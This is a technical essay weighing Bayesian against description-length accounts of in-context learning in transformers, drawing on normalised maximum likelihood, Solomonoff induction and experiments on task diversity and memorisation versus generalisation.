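Every sequential predictor q is exactly Bayesian for some set of tasks and some prior. It gives each whole sequence a probability, the product of the probabilities it assigns to the successive symbols, and these add up to 1 over all sequences of a given length. So q can be treated as a task. If q is the only task, with a prior weight of 1, its posterior weight is always 1 and the posterior predictive is whatever q predicts. In this sense, both the gradient-descent coder and a network that has learned nothing are exactly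 Bayesian.

Less trivial constructions can be just as uninformative. *Bayesian Properties of Normalized Maximum Likelihood and its Fast Computation* (2014) gives priors over coins that reproduce a code designed for the worst case, but these priors change with the length of the sequence, so they can hardly represent a belief about which coins are common.

The claim that a network is Bayesian can therefore be tested only if someone specifies the tasks and the prior independently of the network's predictions. The experiments on small transformers meet this condition because the experimenters chose the training tasks. If Deora and colleagues' networks had preferred simple rules without having trained on simple tasks, that would have counted against the Bayesian account. But if someone infers a large language model's prior from its behaviour and then uses that prior to explain the same behaviour,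 the behaviour cannot count against the explanation. This is the legitimate part of Elmoznino and colleagues' complaint about just-so stories.

The identity between next-token loss and prequential code length is just as permissive. It holds for every sequential predictor, good or bad, so it cannot show that a network has found simple rules. But it lets us compare, in bits, how well a Bayesian mixture, a transformer and a network retrained by gradient descent predict the same dataset, without deciding what tasks any of them assumes or whether the data came from a distribution at all. The description-length account covers more learners than the mixtures over any specified family of tasks, and in that sense Elmoznino and colleagues are right to call it more general.

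The Kolmogorov account does not necessarily predict more than the Bayesian one. When the training sequences come from a known distribution over tasks, the Bayesian mixture has the lowest expected code length, so the two accounts describe the same ideal learner. Their predictions can differ only when there is no such distribution or the network falls short of the ideal. In those cases, minimum code length alone does not determine how the network will behave on a new dataset, because many learners can compress the training datasets equally well and still make different predictions on the next one.

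## Whether description length removes the need for a task distribution

Elmoznino and colleagues say their account needs no well-defined distribution over tasks. The quantities they define don't require one, and some theorems about prediction hold for every possible sequence. But those theorems only compare a predictor with a chosen set of other predictors. To explain why a network that compresses its training datasets should also compress a new one, the description-length account needs an assumption about how the datasets are related.

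### Code length for a single dataset

The Kolmogorov complexity K(D) is defined for any single dataset, even one unlike any other. This is useful for real data, whose source distribution is rarely known. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) gives the example of a professor's email, which could be treated as a draw from all human writing or only from academic writing, and each choice gives a different code. K(D) doesn't require this choice because it depends only on the email and the programs that print it.

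Prequential code length does not require a task distribution either, because it is a sum of losses on one dataset in a fixed order. Elmoznino and colleagues can therefore state and measure their training objective without one, as they claim.

Any computable code, however, favours some regularities over others. Lempel–Ziv compressors approach the best possible compression rate for every source whose statistics are stable over time and can be estimated from a single long sample. Yet Goldberg and colleagues point out that one of these compressors, LZ78, fails to compress the string made by writing the binary numbers in order (0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on), although a very short program can print it.

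### Guarantees that hold for every sequence

Merhav and Feder's *Universal Prediction* (1998) surveys a branch of information theory that makes no assumption about the source. It treats the data as an arbitrary individual sequence, which may not be random. It is unclear at first what can be proved in this setting, because a predictor with the right sequence built in is always perfect, and every predictor does badly on some sequence. For binary data, one such sequence always contains the bit to which the predictor gave the lower probability, so its loss is at least 1 bit per item.

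The solution is to compare the predictor only with a chosen class, such as all coins with a fixed bias. The goal is a single predictor whose regret relative to the best member of the class is small on every sequence. The best member may differ between sequences and is known only in hindsight.

Yuri Shtarkov found the best such predictor for log loss in 1987. Write θ̂(s) for the member of the class that gives sequence s the highest probability. Shtarkov's code, known as normalised maximum likelihood, gives s the probability

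P(s | θ̂(s)) / C, where C = Σ P(s′ | θ̂(s′)), summed over all sequences s′ of the same length.

The best-fit probabilities add up to more than 1 because θ is fitted separately to each sequence. Dividing them by their sum, C, makes them add up to 1, and the regret is then log₂ C bits on every sequence. No other code has a smaller worst-case regret. Any code's probabilities add up to at most 1, so a code that gives one sequence more probability than Shtarkov's code does must give another sequence less, and its regret on that sequence is more than log₂ C bits.

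For two tosses of a coin with unknown bias, the best-fit probabilities are 1 for two heads, 1 for two tails and 1/4 for each mixed sequence. They add up to 2.5, so the code divides each by 2.5 to get probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and the regret is always 1.32 bits. For eight tosses the regret is always 2.09 bits, whereas the Bayesian mixture with a uniform prior on the bias has a regret of 3.17 bits on eight heads and 1.30 bits on four heads and four tails.

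Like the marginal likelihood, C penalises flexibility, but without a prior. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, applies it to two economic theories of choice under risk, each with two parameters. The parameters have overlapping effects in the first theory but different effects in the second, so the second can fit many more patterns. In an experiment with 50 lotteries, log₂ C is 2.7 bits for the first theory and 7.4 for the second. When Cueva simulated data from the first theory, standard criteria that count parameters selected the right theory 48% of the time, compared with 99% for Shtarkov's code. Cueva also notes that the method does not assume that a true distribution exists.

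This is the best case for Elmoznino and colleagues' claim, but the guarantee has limits. The length of the sequence must be known in advance, because the code's probabilities depend on it. After one head, the code gives a second head a probability of 0.8 if there will be two tosses and 0.795 if there will be three. The sum C can also be infinite, as it is for normally distributed data with an unknown mean, and then no code has a finite worst-case regret. In regression, the basic code requires all the inputs beforehand, though *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (2025) describes variants for inputs that depend on earlier outcomes.

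The guarantee also depends on the comparison class. If every coin predicts a sequence badly, a predictor that nearly matches the best coin predicts it badly too. Merhav and Feder describe a duality between the probabilistic setting, which restricts the data but allows any predictor, and the individual-sequence setting, which allows any data but restricts the predictors used for comparison. In practice, the comparison class often consists of the best predictors for some class of sources, so choosing it takes much the same judgement as choosing a set of tasks.

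### How a worst-case criterion produces a prior

Suppose someone has a list of tasks but refuses to say how common each one is. They want a code q whose expected regret is as small as possible on whichever task is worst for it. According to the redundancy-capacity theorem, which several information theorists found independently, the best code is a Bayesian mixture:

min over q of max over θ of D(P_θ‖q) = max over w of Σ w(θ) D(P_θ‖M_w).

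On the left, D(P_θ‖q) is the expected regret of q when the data come from task θ. On the right, M_w is the Bayesian mixture with prior w, and the sum is the average information, in bits, that the data carry about the task. The prior that makes this sum largest is called least favourable, and its mixture is the code that solves the problem on the left.

Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and we want a code for a single toss. If the code gives heads a probability of 3/4, as equal prior weights would, its expected regret is 0.42 bits for the two-headed coin and 0.21 for the fair one. Raising the probability to 0.8 makes both regrets 0.32 bits, and any other value makes one of them larger. A prior of 2/5 on the fair coin and 3/5 on the two-headed one also gives heads a probability of 0.8, so someone who minimizes the larger regret without choosing a prior still predicts as if they held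 this one.

Merhav and Feder add a result that does not depend on the worst-case criterion. For any code, there is a mixture of the tasks whose expected regret is no higher than the code's on any task in the list. A learner that isn't Bayesian, such as gradient descent, therefore cannot achieve a shorter expected code length than every mixture on such a list, although it may be much easier to compute.

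The theorem supports part of each side's case. A prior can be useful even where no task distribution exists, because the least favourable prior represents neither a belief nor how often tasks occur. But compression doesn't make priors unnecessary, since the best worst-case code has one built in. Next-token training minimises a sum over datasets rather than the worst case, so a kind of task that appears a thousand times counts a thousand times as much as one that appears once.

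### From past datasets to the next one

That sum is the number of datasets times their average code length, so a finite meta-dataset always defines a distribution that gives each of its members equal weight. A network that minimised the sum perfectly would fit that distribution. For 10,000 different sequences, the best code gives each one a probability of 1/10,000, which takes 13.3 bits per sequence however long the sequences are. It gives every other sequence zero probability, so its loss on any new sequence is infinite.

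Real networks do not reach this minimum, partly because they lack the capacity and partly because training stops early or keeps supplying new data. Their success on new datasets therefore depends on something besides the objective.

Elmoznino and colleagues write that training yields a learner that minimises compression length "in expectation over datasets". An expectation requires a distribution. If that distribution is an equal weighting of the training datasets, the claim applies only to those datasets. If it includes datasets the network has not seen, the claim assumes that old and new datasets come from a common source, or at least resemble each other in the ways that matter for prediction.

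One could try to avoid assuming a task distribution by applying the individual-sequence approach to a stream of datasets instead of a single one. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate learners and a long stream of datasets. A mixture of the candidates that updates its weights after every item needs at most 10 bits more than the best candidate to encode the entire stream. This holds whatever the datasets are, so it requires no task distribution. However, the guarantee covers only the total, so it does not ensure a short code for the next dataset, and the best candidate may be poor. The mixture must also keep adjusting its weights from one dataset to the next, whereas a trained network starts every prompt with the same weights.

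### Comparing with every computable predictor

Solomonoff induction has a comparison class that contains every computable predictor, and its regret relative to any such predictor ν is at most K(ν) bits on every sequence. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, distinguishes two ways to read this result. The first is that the method will find the truth, which assumes that the data come from a computable source. That assumption is very weak, but it is still about the world. The second is that the method will do about as well as any method people could use, which assumes only that usable methods are computable.

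The second reading avoids an assumption about nature, but an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam limits its use. For any computable predictor, such as a trained network, one can build a sequence by always choosing a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. The predictor loses at least 1 bit per item on this sequence, while a program that contains the predictor can compute the sequence and so predict it perfectly. Therefore, no computable learner can keep its regret bounded relative to every computable predictor. Solomonoff induction achieves this only because it is uncomputable.

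Another difficulty is that K depends on the universal machine. The invariance theorem limits how much. If U and V are universal machines, U can run any program for V with the help of an interpreter, so

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c,

where c is the length of the interpreter and does not depend on x. The same holds in the other direction with a different constant. For long enough data the constant becomes negligible, but no single constant works for all pairs of machines. Given any dataset D, one can build a machine that prints D when its program is the single bit 0 and otherwise expects a 1 followed by an ordinary program. On this machine D has a complexity of 1 bit, and every other object's complexity goes up by only 1 bit.

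In an appendix, Elmoznino and colleagues call the worry about this dependence overblown. They propose using reasonable programming languages, with no special commands for particular objects, so that the constants stay fairly small. That is sensible for a gigabyte of text, but 20 yes-or-no labels in a prompt take at most about 20 bits to write out, and an interpreter for one ordinary language in another can easily take thousands. With so little data, the theorem does not settle which of two rules is simpler. The answer depends on which language we judge reasonable, and under a universal prior this amounts to a judgement about which rules are likely.

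Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a poor choice of machine can weaken the error bound for Solomonoff induction. When Solomonoff induction predicts a deterministic sequence, it makes at most on the order of K errors, where K is the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. If the machine has no programs shorter than m bits, this bound cannot rule out an error on each of the first m items.

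Their main results concern AIXI, an idealised agent that uses a universal prior over environments to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. For any computable policy, there is a universal prior that puts high weight on an environment in which deviating from the policy leads to zero reward forever. AIXI then follows the policy for as long as it expects more than a negligible reward from it, and so doesn't find out whether deviating would really lead to zero reward. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding an exploration mechanism can reduce such problems.

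These failures do not carry over to in-context prediction. A predictor sees the next item whatever it predicted, so the data can correct a bad prior, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter say that prediction and compression work for any choice of machine, in the sense that the choice changes the error bound only by a constant. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that predictions from different Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate, but computable approximations to them do not always converge. A trained network is at best such an approximation, so the convergence result doesn't automatically apply to it.

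### Whether simplicity needs a justification

The description-length account explains generalisation by a preference for simple rules, so it matters whether that preference can be justified without assumptions about the data. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) examines an argument that seems to justify it this way. Solomonoff's predictors favour sequences with short descriptions, and theorems show that these predictors are reliable, so it seems to follow that predictors that favour simplicity are reliable.

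Sterkenburg's objection uses a theorem that Solomonoff's predictors are exactly the Bayesian mixtures over all effective sources, meaning sources whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. A Bayesian mixture is reliable whenever the true source is in the mixture. In these terms, the argument for preferring simplicity is that predictors that assume an effective source are reliable if the source is effective. This is true but does not justify the preference, because the reliability follows from assuming at the start that the source is effective.

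The proof of eventual reliability does not depend on favouring the simplest sources, because it holds for any prior that gives every effective source some positive weight. If the million sources with the shortest programs had a combined weight of one in a billion and one of them were true, the mixture would still converge on the right predictions, though it would take longer.

Sterkenburg limits the criticism to Solomonoff's theory and says it does not apply directly to the minimum description length principle. That principle measures the complexity of whole models, as log₂ C does, rather than the length of the shortest program for one rule. Elmoznino and colleagues appeal to the principle but define simplicity as low K(p), so the criticism applies to their inference that a rule with a short program is likely to be true.

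In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) defend simplicity on empirical grounds. No-free-lunch theorems show that all learners have the same average accuracy on unseen examples if every possible labelling is equally likely. Goldblum and colleagues point out that almost all such labellings are incompressible, and they prove a version of the theorem in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. If n labels are drawn at random from two classes, then with high probability no model p can save more than about K(p)/n bits per label, where K(p) is the length in bits of the model's shortest description. With a million labels, a model with a 100,000-bit description can save at most about 0.1 bits per label.

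Real labels, by contrast, can often be compressed. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of image collections and of many tables from unrelated fields. The result, including the compressed weights and the decoding program, often took far fewer bits than listing the labels would. Convolutional networks are designed for images, but they also did well on tables of ad clicks and airline delays after the researchers rearranged each row into a picture.

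They also found a bias toward simplicity in language models. They generated number sequences from small arithmetic expressions and used the size of each expression as a computable measure of complexity. GPT-3 gave higher probability to sequences from smaller expressions, and this bias was stronger in its larger versions. Networks with random weights were also biased toward simple sequences, which suggests a possible source of simplicity other than the training tasks. This result does not show that the bias survives training, and the networks that Deora and colleagues trained only on complex Markov chains showed no bias toward simpler ones.

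This is a good reply to the claim that learning across many domains is impossible, but it still needs an assumption about tasks. It assumes that the tasks people care about tend to have low complexity, and gives evidence for this. The evidence easily rules out uniformly random labels but leaves a huge range of possible task distributions. People also tend to publish datasets they expect a classifier to learn, so the problems in these collections are probably simpler than the world's problems in general.

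### The cost of describing a trained learner

A complete description of a dataset includes the learner, as the bound K(D) ≤ L(D; T) + K(T) shows. K(T), the length of the learner's own description, matters less when many datasets share the learner. A network with 2 million weights at 16 bits each takes 32 million bits to write down, which is 3,200 bits per dataset if 10,000 datasets share it, but the full 32 million for a single new prompt.

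A learner trained on synthetic tasks has a much shorter description, consisting of the training script and its random seed. Rerunning the script with that seed would produce the same network. If the script takes ten kilobytes, K(T) is at most about 80,000 bits. The script has to generate the training data, so it contains the task sampler, which is a program for the task distribution. The learner's description is therefore short partly because the task distribution also has a short description.

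The same script can also print the training datasets without training a network, since the seed determines the random numbers. The shortest description of a synthetic meta-dataset is therefore probably close to the task sampler plus a seed. When Kolmogorov complexity is applied to the whole meta-dataset instead of one dataset at a time, the task distribution reappears as part of the best compression.

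K(T) also enters the kind of theorem that could turn compression into a guarantee about new tasks. Goldblum and colleagues use a standard bound for a rule with description length K that has been fitted to n examples, with errors on a scale from 0 to 1. With probability 1 − δ,

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

The bound does not assume that simple rules are likely to be true. If no simple rule fits the data, the guarantee is weak. The bound applies to in-context learning if the learner takes the place of the rule and whole tasks take the place of examples. With 32 million training tasks, as in Garg and colleagues' regression experiment, and δ = 0.01, a learner with an 80,000-bit description would do at most 0.03 worse on new tasks than on the training tasks. If the description were that network's 9.5 million weights at 32 bits each, the allowed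 gap would be 1.8, and the bound would be useless.

However, the theorem requires all examples, including new ones, to be independent draws from one distribution. In the in-context version, this means the tasks must come from a task distribution. No one has to know that distribution or write down a true prior, which is an advantage over calculating an exact posterior predictive. But the guarantee fails if the distribution changes between training and use.

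Large language models have no short script of this kind, because the script would need to include the training text. In Delétang and colleagues' early test on a gigabyte of Wikipedia, the weights of Llama 2 were far larger than the savings from compression. At the same rate of compression, the savings would equal the size of the weights after about 15 gigabytes of similar text. Whether the model counts as a good compressor therefore depends on the collection of data it has to compress.

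Trained transformers can save more space than their weights take up. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, with millions of weights, on 165 gigabytes of text, images, audio or mixtures of these. They then used the networks to compress a gigabyte of each type from sources outside the training data. Even with the weights included, the networks could beat general-purpose compressors such as gzip and specialised ones such as FLAC. On audio they reached 49% of the original size, compared with 54% for FLAC. But transfer to types of data absent from training was generally weak. So a network can compress well even when its weights are counted, and still depend on new data resembling its training data.

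### Just-so stories on both sides

Elmoznino and colleagues' complaint about just-so stories is fair when nobody has specified the network's initial prior. But their own example of tasks built from reusable parts has the same weakness, because if the network fails to generalise, one can say that it lacked the bias toward combining parts.

Researchers can choose an architecture without knowing its biases. For example, Elmoznino and colleagues do not analyse in depth why their Mamba networks beat the transformer without a bottleneck on hidden Markov models but lost to it on Mastermind. Researchers can learn something about the initial prior by drawing random weights and seeing which functions or sequences the untrained networks favour, much as Goldblum and colleagues did.

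Either explanation becomes testable when someone states it before the experiment. For tasks with reusable parts, a Bayesian could specify a prior under which the parts combine independently, then use an existing formula to calculate the expected code length on combinations left out of training. A defender of the description-length account could predict which of two architectures will have the shorter code on those combinations, and by how much. But the size of that difference cannot yet be calculated from a bias toward combining parts, so the defender would first have to specify how strong the bias is and how to measure it without using the results it is supposed to explain.

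## Why models trained on many tasks stop following the training prior

When a network is trained on a fixed list of tasks, the training prior gives equal weight to every task on the list and zero weight to all others. The predictions of small transformers match the posterior predictive for this prior when the list is short but depart from it when the list is long, even though this makes their training loss somewhat higher. Elmoznino and colleagues cite this result as evidence against the Bayesian account. The result is equally hard to reconcile with their own account, because the training loss is also a code length.

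### Regression with a finite pool of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) reported the result in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They drew a pool of weight vectors from an eight-dimensional standard normal distribution and trained transformers only on regression problems that used these vectors. Each prompt had up to 16 examples, with new inputs and new noise of variance 0.25. They compared the transformers with two exact Bayesian predictors.

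The prior of the first is the pool itself. This pool predictor weights each vector wᵢ by how well it fits the examples and averages:

ŵ = Σ pᵢ wᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp[−Σ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²].

The first predictor has the lowest possible expected loss on the training tasks. The second is ridge regression, whose prior is the whole normal distribution that the training tasks came from, so it is the best predictor for new tasks from that distribution.

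The pool predictor and ridge regression can differ widely on a new task. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, the pool contains only the slopes 1 and 3, and a prompt has five examples, all with x = 1 and y = 1.8. The pool predictor gives slope 1 odds of about 3,000 to 1 over slope 3, so its prediction at x = 1 is almost exactly 1. Ridge regression predicts 9/5.25, or 1.71. More examples like these bring ridge regression closer to 1.8, while the pool predictor puts even more probability on the wrong slope.

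Raventós and colleagues' main network had eight layers and trained on 128 million prompts. With pools of up to about 64 vectors, its errors closely matched those of the pool predictor, so it did very well on pool vectors and badly on new ones. With larger pools, it did better than the pool predictor on new vectors and worse on pool vectors. With 32,768 vectors in the pool, it did about as well as ridge regression on new vectors, including those midway between two pool vectors, while the pool predictor still did clearly worse.

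This could mean that the networks with large pools had not trained for long enough. If so, more training should bring them closer to the pool predictor. Raventós and colleagues tested this by giving the network more prompts per task from the same pool. The network moved closer to the pool predictor for pools of up to 16,384 tasks, but closer to ridge regression for pools of 32,768 tasks or more. They call the point between these two sizes the task-diversity threshold. A four-layer network had a lower threshold, about 2,900 tasks, which stayed the same when they trained the network for four times as long.

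The thresholds are far too low for the pool to cover the normal distribution densely enough to make the two predictors agree. They were roughly 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 tasks in 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, so they about doubled each time the dimension doubled, while the number of vectors needed to cover the space grows exponentially with the dimension. When the pool came from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal distribution, the network approached the best predictor for that distribution rather than ridge regression.

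### Two accounts with the same difficulty

Raventós and colleagues call this behaviour non-Bayesian because the network does not use its training distribution as its prior. Ridge regression is still exact Bayesian prediction, but its prior is a distribution from which the network received only a finite sample of tasks during training. The result is consistent with the proof that the posterior predictive minimises expected loss, because the proof does not cover what a network will do if training stops short of the minimum. These networks stopped near a predictor whose prior is much broader than the training distribution.

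The description-length account has the same problem, because the pool predictor also gives the shortest code for the training datasets. A network that behaves like ridge regression compresses its training data less well than it could. The vector it infers from a prompt isn't simpler than a pool vector either, since both are eight arbitrary numbers. The learner itself is simpler, because ridge regression needs only a short formula, while the pool predictor needs a formula and a list of thousands of vectors.

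The experiments give some support to Elmoznino and colleagues' conjecture that the network lacked the capacity for a long list of tasks and learned something broader instead. If the networks have the usual proportions for this architecture, the main one has about 1.6 million weights and the four-layer one about 200,000. The main network therefore has about eight times as many weights, and its threshold was also about eight times as high. A penalty on large weights lowered the threshold but also made predictions worse.

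Making the main network wider did not raise its threshold. Raw storage doesn't seem to be the limit, because 32,768 vectors contain only 262,144 numbers, though the network also needs weights to compare those vectors with the prompt. Raventós and colleagues tested one simple version of the capacity idea, in which the network stores the pool vectors only approximately. They replaced each vector in the pool predictor's prior with a small cloud of possible vectors and chose the cloud width that worked best on new tasks. The network still did better than this predictor.

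### Generalisation that fades

Capacity alone also can't explain why one network might generalise early in training and memorise later. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found this shift using images of handwritten characters. Each training sequence contained eight labelled images followed by an unlabelled one, and three of the eight showed the same character as the unlabelled one. The network could copy the label from those three. Because each character always had the same label, it could also memorise the labels and ignore the context.

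To test whether the network was copying labels from the sequence, Singh and colleagues gave it sequences with two characters whose labels they had reassigned at random, so that only copying could succeed. Accuracy on this test rose early in training and then declined, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study of the same setup ended before the decline because it stopped training after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked, whereas most of these runs lasted 50 million. Copying was enough to label every training sequence correctly, so nothing in the training data required the network to stop copying.

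The decline was slower when there were more characters to memorise. With 256,000 training images in total, 12,800 characters with 20 images each gave a higher peak and a slower decline than 1,600 characters with 160 each. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the decline. Making the network deeper had no consistent effect.

The same thing happens in regression. When Raventós and colleagues trained four-layer networks on task pools below the threshold, the networks' predictions first moved towards ridge regression and then away from it, and the turning point came later for larger pools. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) calls this pattern "transient ridge" and explains it by a trade-off between loss and complexity that changes during training.

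### A prior over strategies

A Bayesian who didn't know that training tasks would repeat might behave similarly, starting with a broad prior and moving to the list of training tasks as evidence of repetition built up. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a formula whose hypotheses are two whole strategies for predicting. The memorising predictor uses the list of training tasks as its prior, and the generalising predictor uses the distribution that the list came from.

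They tested the formula in three settings:

- **Balls and urns.** Each task is an urn with its own proportions of ball types, and the network predicts the next ball. The memorising predictor works out which training urn the balls probably came from. The generalising predictor adds one to the count of each type so far and predicts in proportion.
- **Regression.** The memorising predictor is the pool predictor, and the generalising one is ridge regression.
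- **Classification.** The network sees noisy items with labels and must label a noisy copy of one of them. The memorising predictor ignores the context and compares the copy with stored training items, while the generalising predictor compares it with the items in the context.

In all three settings, training on more tasks shifted transformers towards the generalising predictor. For medium-sized lists, longer training shifted them back towards the memorising predictor.

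Wurgaft and colleagues apply Bayes' rule to the two strategies, with the training data as evidence. In base-2 logarithms, after N training steps,

log₂ (odds of memorising) = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − (K_mem^β − K_gen^β).

The first term is the loss saved. ΔL is how many bits lower the memorising predictor's average loss is on the training tasks. For an ideal Bayesian, each sequence would add the full ΔL to the evidence, so the evidence would grow in proportion to N. Networks learn less from each additional step, and the exponent 1 − α accounts for this. If α is 0.5, four times as much training provides only twice as much evidence. γ sets the scale of the term.

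The second term is the complexity penalty. K_mem and K_gen estimate the Kolmogorov complexities of the two predictors, and each predictor has a prior weight proportional to 2^(−K^β). This imitates the universal prior, with β adjusting for how strongly complexity is penalized in a transformer. The network's output should then be an average of the two predictors' outputs, weighted by these odds.

To estimate K, Wurgaft and colleagues wrote each predictor as a Python program, removed the comments and added any data it needs, such as the table of training urns. They compressed the code and data together with four standard programs and used the smallest compressed size. The estimate for the memorising predictor grows with the number of tasks because the table does. They left out the software library that both predictors use, so the estimate doesn't account for the possibility that some of the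 library's operations are much harder for a transformer than others.

### One comparison in numbers

These invented values show how the terms interact. Let α and β both be 0.5 and γ be 10. The generalising predictor compresses to 2,500 bits and the memorising one to 22,500. The square roots are 50 and 150, so the memorising predictor's complexity term is 100 bits higher. If its loss is 0.05 bits lower, its loss term is lower by 0.5 × √N.

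| Training steps | Loss saved | Complexity paid | Weight of memorising predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 bits | 100 bits | almost 0 |
| 39,000 | 98.7 bits | 100 bits | 29% |
| 40,000 | 100 bits | 100 bits | 50% |
| 41,000 | 101.2 bits | 100 bits | 70% |
| 90,000 | 150 bits | 100 bits | almost 100% |

The network generalises for most of the first 40,000 steps and then switches quickly, because each bit of difference doubles the odds.

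Now suppose a longer list of tasks raises the memorising predictor's size to 90,000 bits and the complexity penalty to 250 bits. A longer list also covers the task distribution better, which brings the two predictors closer together, so suppose the advantage in loss falls to 0.025 bits. The crossover now comes after a million steps, 25 times as many as before. An experimenter who stopped at 500,000 steps would conclude that the network had passed a task-diversity threshold. In this framework, the threshold and the fading of generalisation result from the same trade-off at different list lengths.

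### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only α, β and γ to the transformers' outputs, for each of 72 combinations of setting, network width, context length and task dimension. Each combination had 11 training runs, with different numbers of tasks up to 4,096. They used 80% of the pairs of training time and task number for fitting and the rest for testing. On average, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the regression outputs. Its mean agreement with the network was 0.92 in classification, and its mean rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns.

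Any formula that moves smoothly from one predictor to the other might do fairly well, since the networks' outputs mostly lie between the two. A harder test is whether three parameters can put the boundary in the right place for every list length and training time. Wurgaft and colleagues did not fit the formula's weights to the network's measured position between the two predictors, yet the weights correlated with it at 0.98 to 0.99. Removing any of the three parameters made the fit worse. Without β the penalty on complexity was much too strong, and without α memorisation came much too early.

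The formula does not apply to the earliest part of training, when the network resembles neither predictor. In three classification conditions, the networks also memorised short lists more readily than the complexity estimates implied, so Wurgaft and colleagues afterwards multiplied the size of the generalising program by five to improve the fit. The need for this correction suggests that the size of compressed Python code is only a rough guide to what is simple for a transformer. Carroll and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the complexity of the trained network itself with the local learning coefficient, which is roughly the number of parameters the network effectively uses. But this measure can't give the complexity of an idealised predictor, so it does not provide a formula like Wurgaft and colleagues'.

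The framework also suggests that larger networks will memorise more, because they can represent complex predictors more easily. Networks with wider feedforward layers did memorise more, and the fitted β fell roughly exponentially with width. But Wurgaft and colleagues fitted β separately for each width, so the formula describes this effect without predicting its size.

It makes a more definite prediction about the time to memorisation, which comes from setting the odds to 1:

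N* = [(K_mem^β − K_gen^β) / (γ ΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

The time networks take to memorise their training tasks should grow faster than the number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues tested this on urn tasks, training for up to 10 million steps on the longest list, which had 512 tasks. The time did grow this way, but networks trained on the two longest lists memorised more slowly than predicted. The experiment also relied on a learning rate that decreased during training. With a constant rate, some networks stopped partway between the two predictors, although the formula predicts that they would memorise completely. In regression, a decreasing rate fixed this after 500 warm-up steps but not after 5,000.

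The formula conflicts with Raventós and colleagues' claim that, above the threshold, more training only brings a network closer to ridge regression. If memorising lowers the loss at all, the first term grows without limit, so the formula predicts that the network will eventually memorise. Wurgaft and colleagues found that regression networks with 256 or 512 tasks moved closer to both predictors during training, but faster towards the memorising one, and they consider the claim refuted. But Raventós and colleagues made the claim about far longer lists of tasks, so I would treat the question as open for tens of thousands of tasks.

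### What the trade-off borrows from each account

Wurgaft and colleagues argue that the useful question is under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. Their framework is Bayesian at two levels, since each strategy is a posterior predictive and Bayes' rule sets the strategies' weights. But the prior over strategies penalises description length, and without that penalty the framework could not explain why networks generalise first.

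The penalty applies to the learner, not to the rule it infers from a prompt. If α were 0 and β and γ were 1, the formula would compare two complete descriptions of the training data, each consisting of a predictor's program and the data's code length under that predictor. This is the bound L(D; T) + K(T) from the description-length account, applied to the whole meta-dataset. Elmoznino and colleagues' training objective contains only the first term, which favours memorising. The experiments therefore support a role for simplicity, but through K(T), the term that next-token loss leaves out.

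The resemblance to Solomonoff induction is limited. The fits require β below 1, which is a weaker penalty than K itself. With such a β, the weights 2^(−K^β) would sum to infinity over all computable predictors, because the number of predictors roughly doubles with each additional bit of complexity. The weights work as a prior here because there are only two candidates.

The weights in the formula also depend only on training, not on the prompt. A full Bayesian mixture of the two strategies would update them with each example. In the two-slope case, five examples near 1.8 are evidence against the whole pool, so the generalising predictor should gain weight within the prompt. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula only to sequences from training tasks, where this updating matters less, and left new tasks to later work.

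### Whether the predictors have their own circuits

A network could match an average of two predictors without having a separate mechanism for each. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked for separate mechanisms in two-layer transformers trained on a fixed pool of Markov chains with ten states. A network can memorise or generalise, and in either case it can use the frequencies of single states or of neighbouring pairs, which gives four possible predictors. The networks went through phases that matched all four.

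Gibson and colleagues traced the circuit behind each phase by replacing the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average and measuring the effect on the output. When the network generalised from pairs, it used an induction head. The first attention layer records at each position which state came before, and the second finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads off what followed them. When the network memorised from pairs, it used a circuit they call a task recognition head, in which the second attention layer averages information about all the pairs into a single vector and a feedforward layer uses it to retrieve a stored chain.

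They then took the vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the network was reading a sequence from another. The network's predictions switched to the first chain's transition probabilities. This is better evidence for the Bayesian description than a match between internal states alone, because changing the vector changed the predictions as expected. Simple decoders also suggested that the vector represents the posterior over the stored chains rather than the transition statistics themselves.

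With fewer than about 94 chains, the network went from using single-state frequencies straight to memorising. With more, it first formed an induction head and later replaced it with the memorising circuit. The time before this replacement rose steeply with the number of chains. By extrapolating this trend, Gibson and colleagues estimate that the replacement would never happen beyond about 7,000 chains, though a second method gave about 5,000.

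The lower threshold depends on how fast the network learns two competing circuits. An induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorising takes longer for larger pools, and whichever circuit gets ahead reduces the training signal to the other. Slowing the formation of the induction head roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorisation, by telling the network which chain it was reading, raised it about tenfold. Slowing one circuit doesn't change either predictor's loss or program length, so Wurgaft and colleagues' formula could account for the doubling only if its fitted parameters changed.

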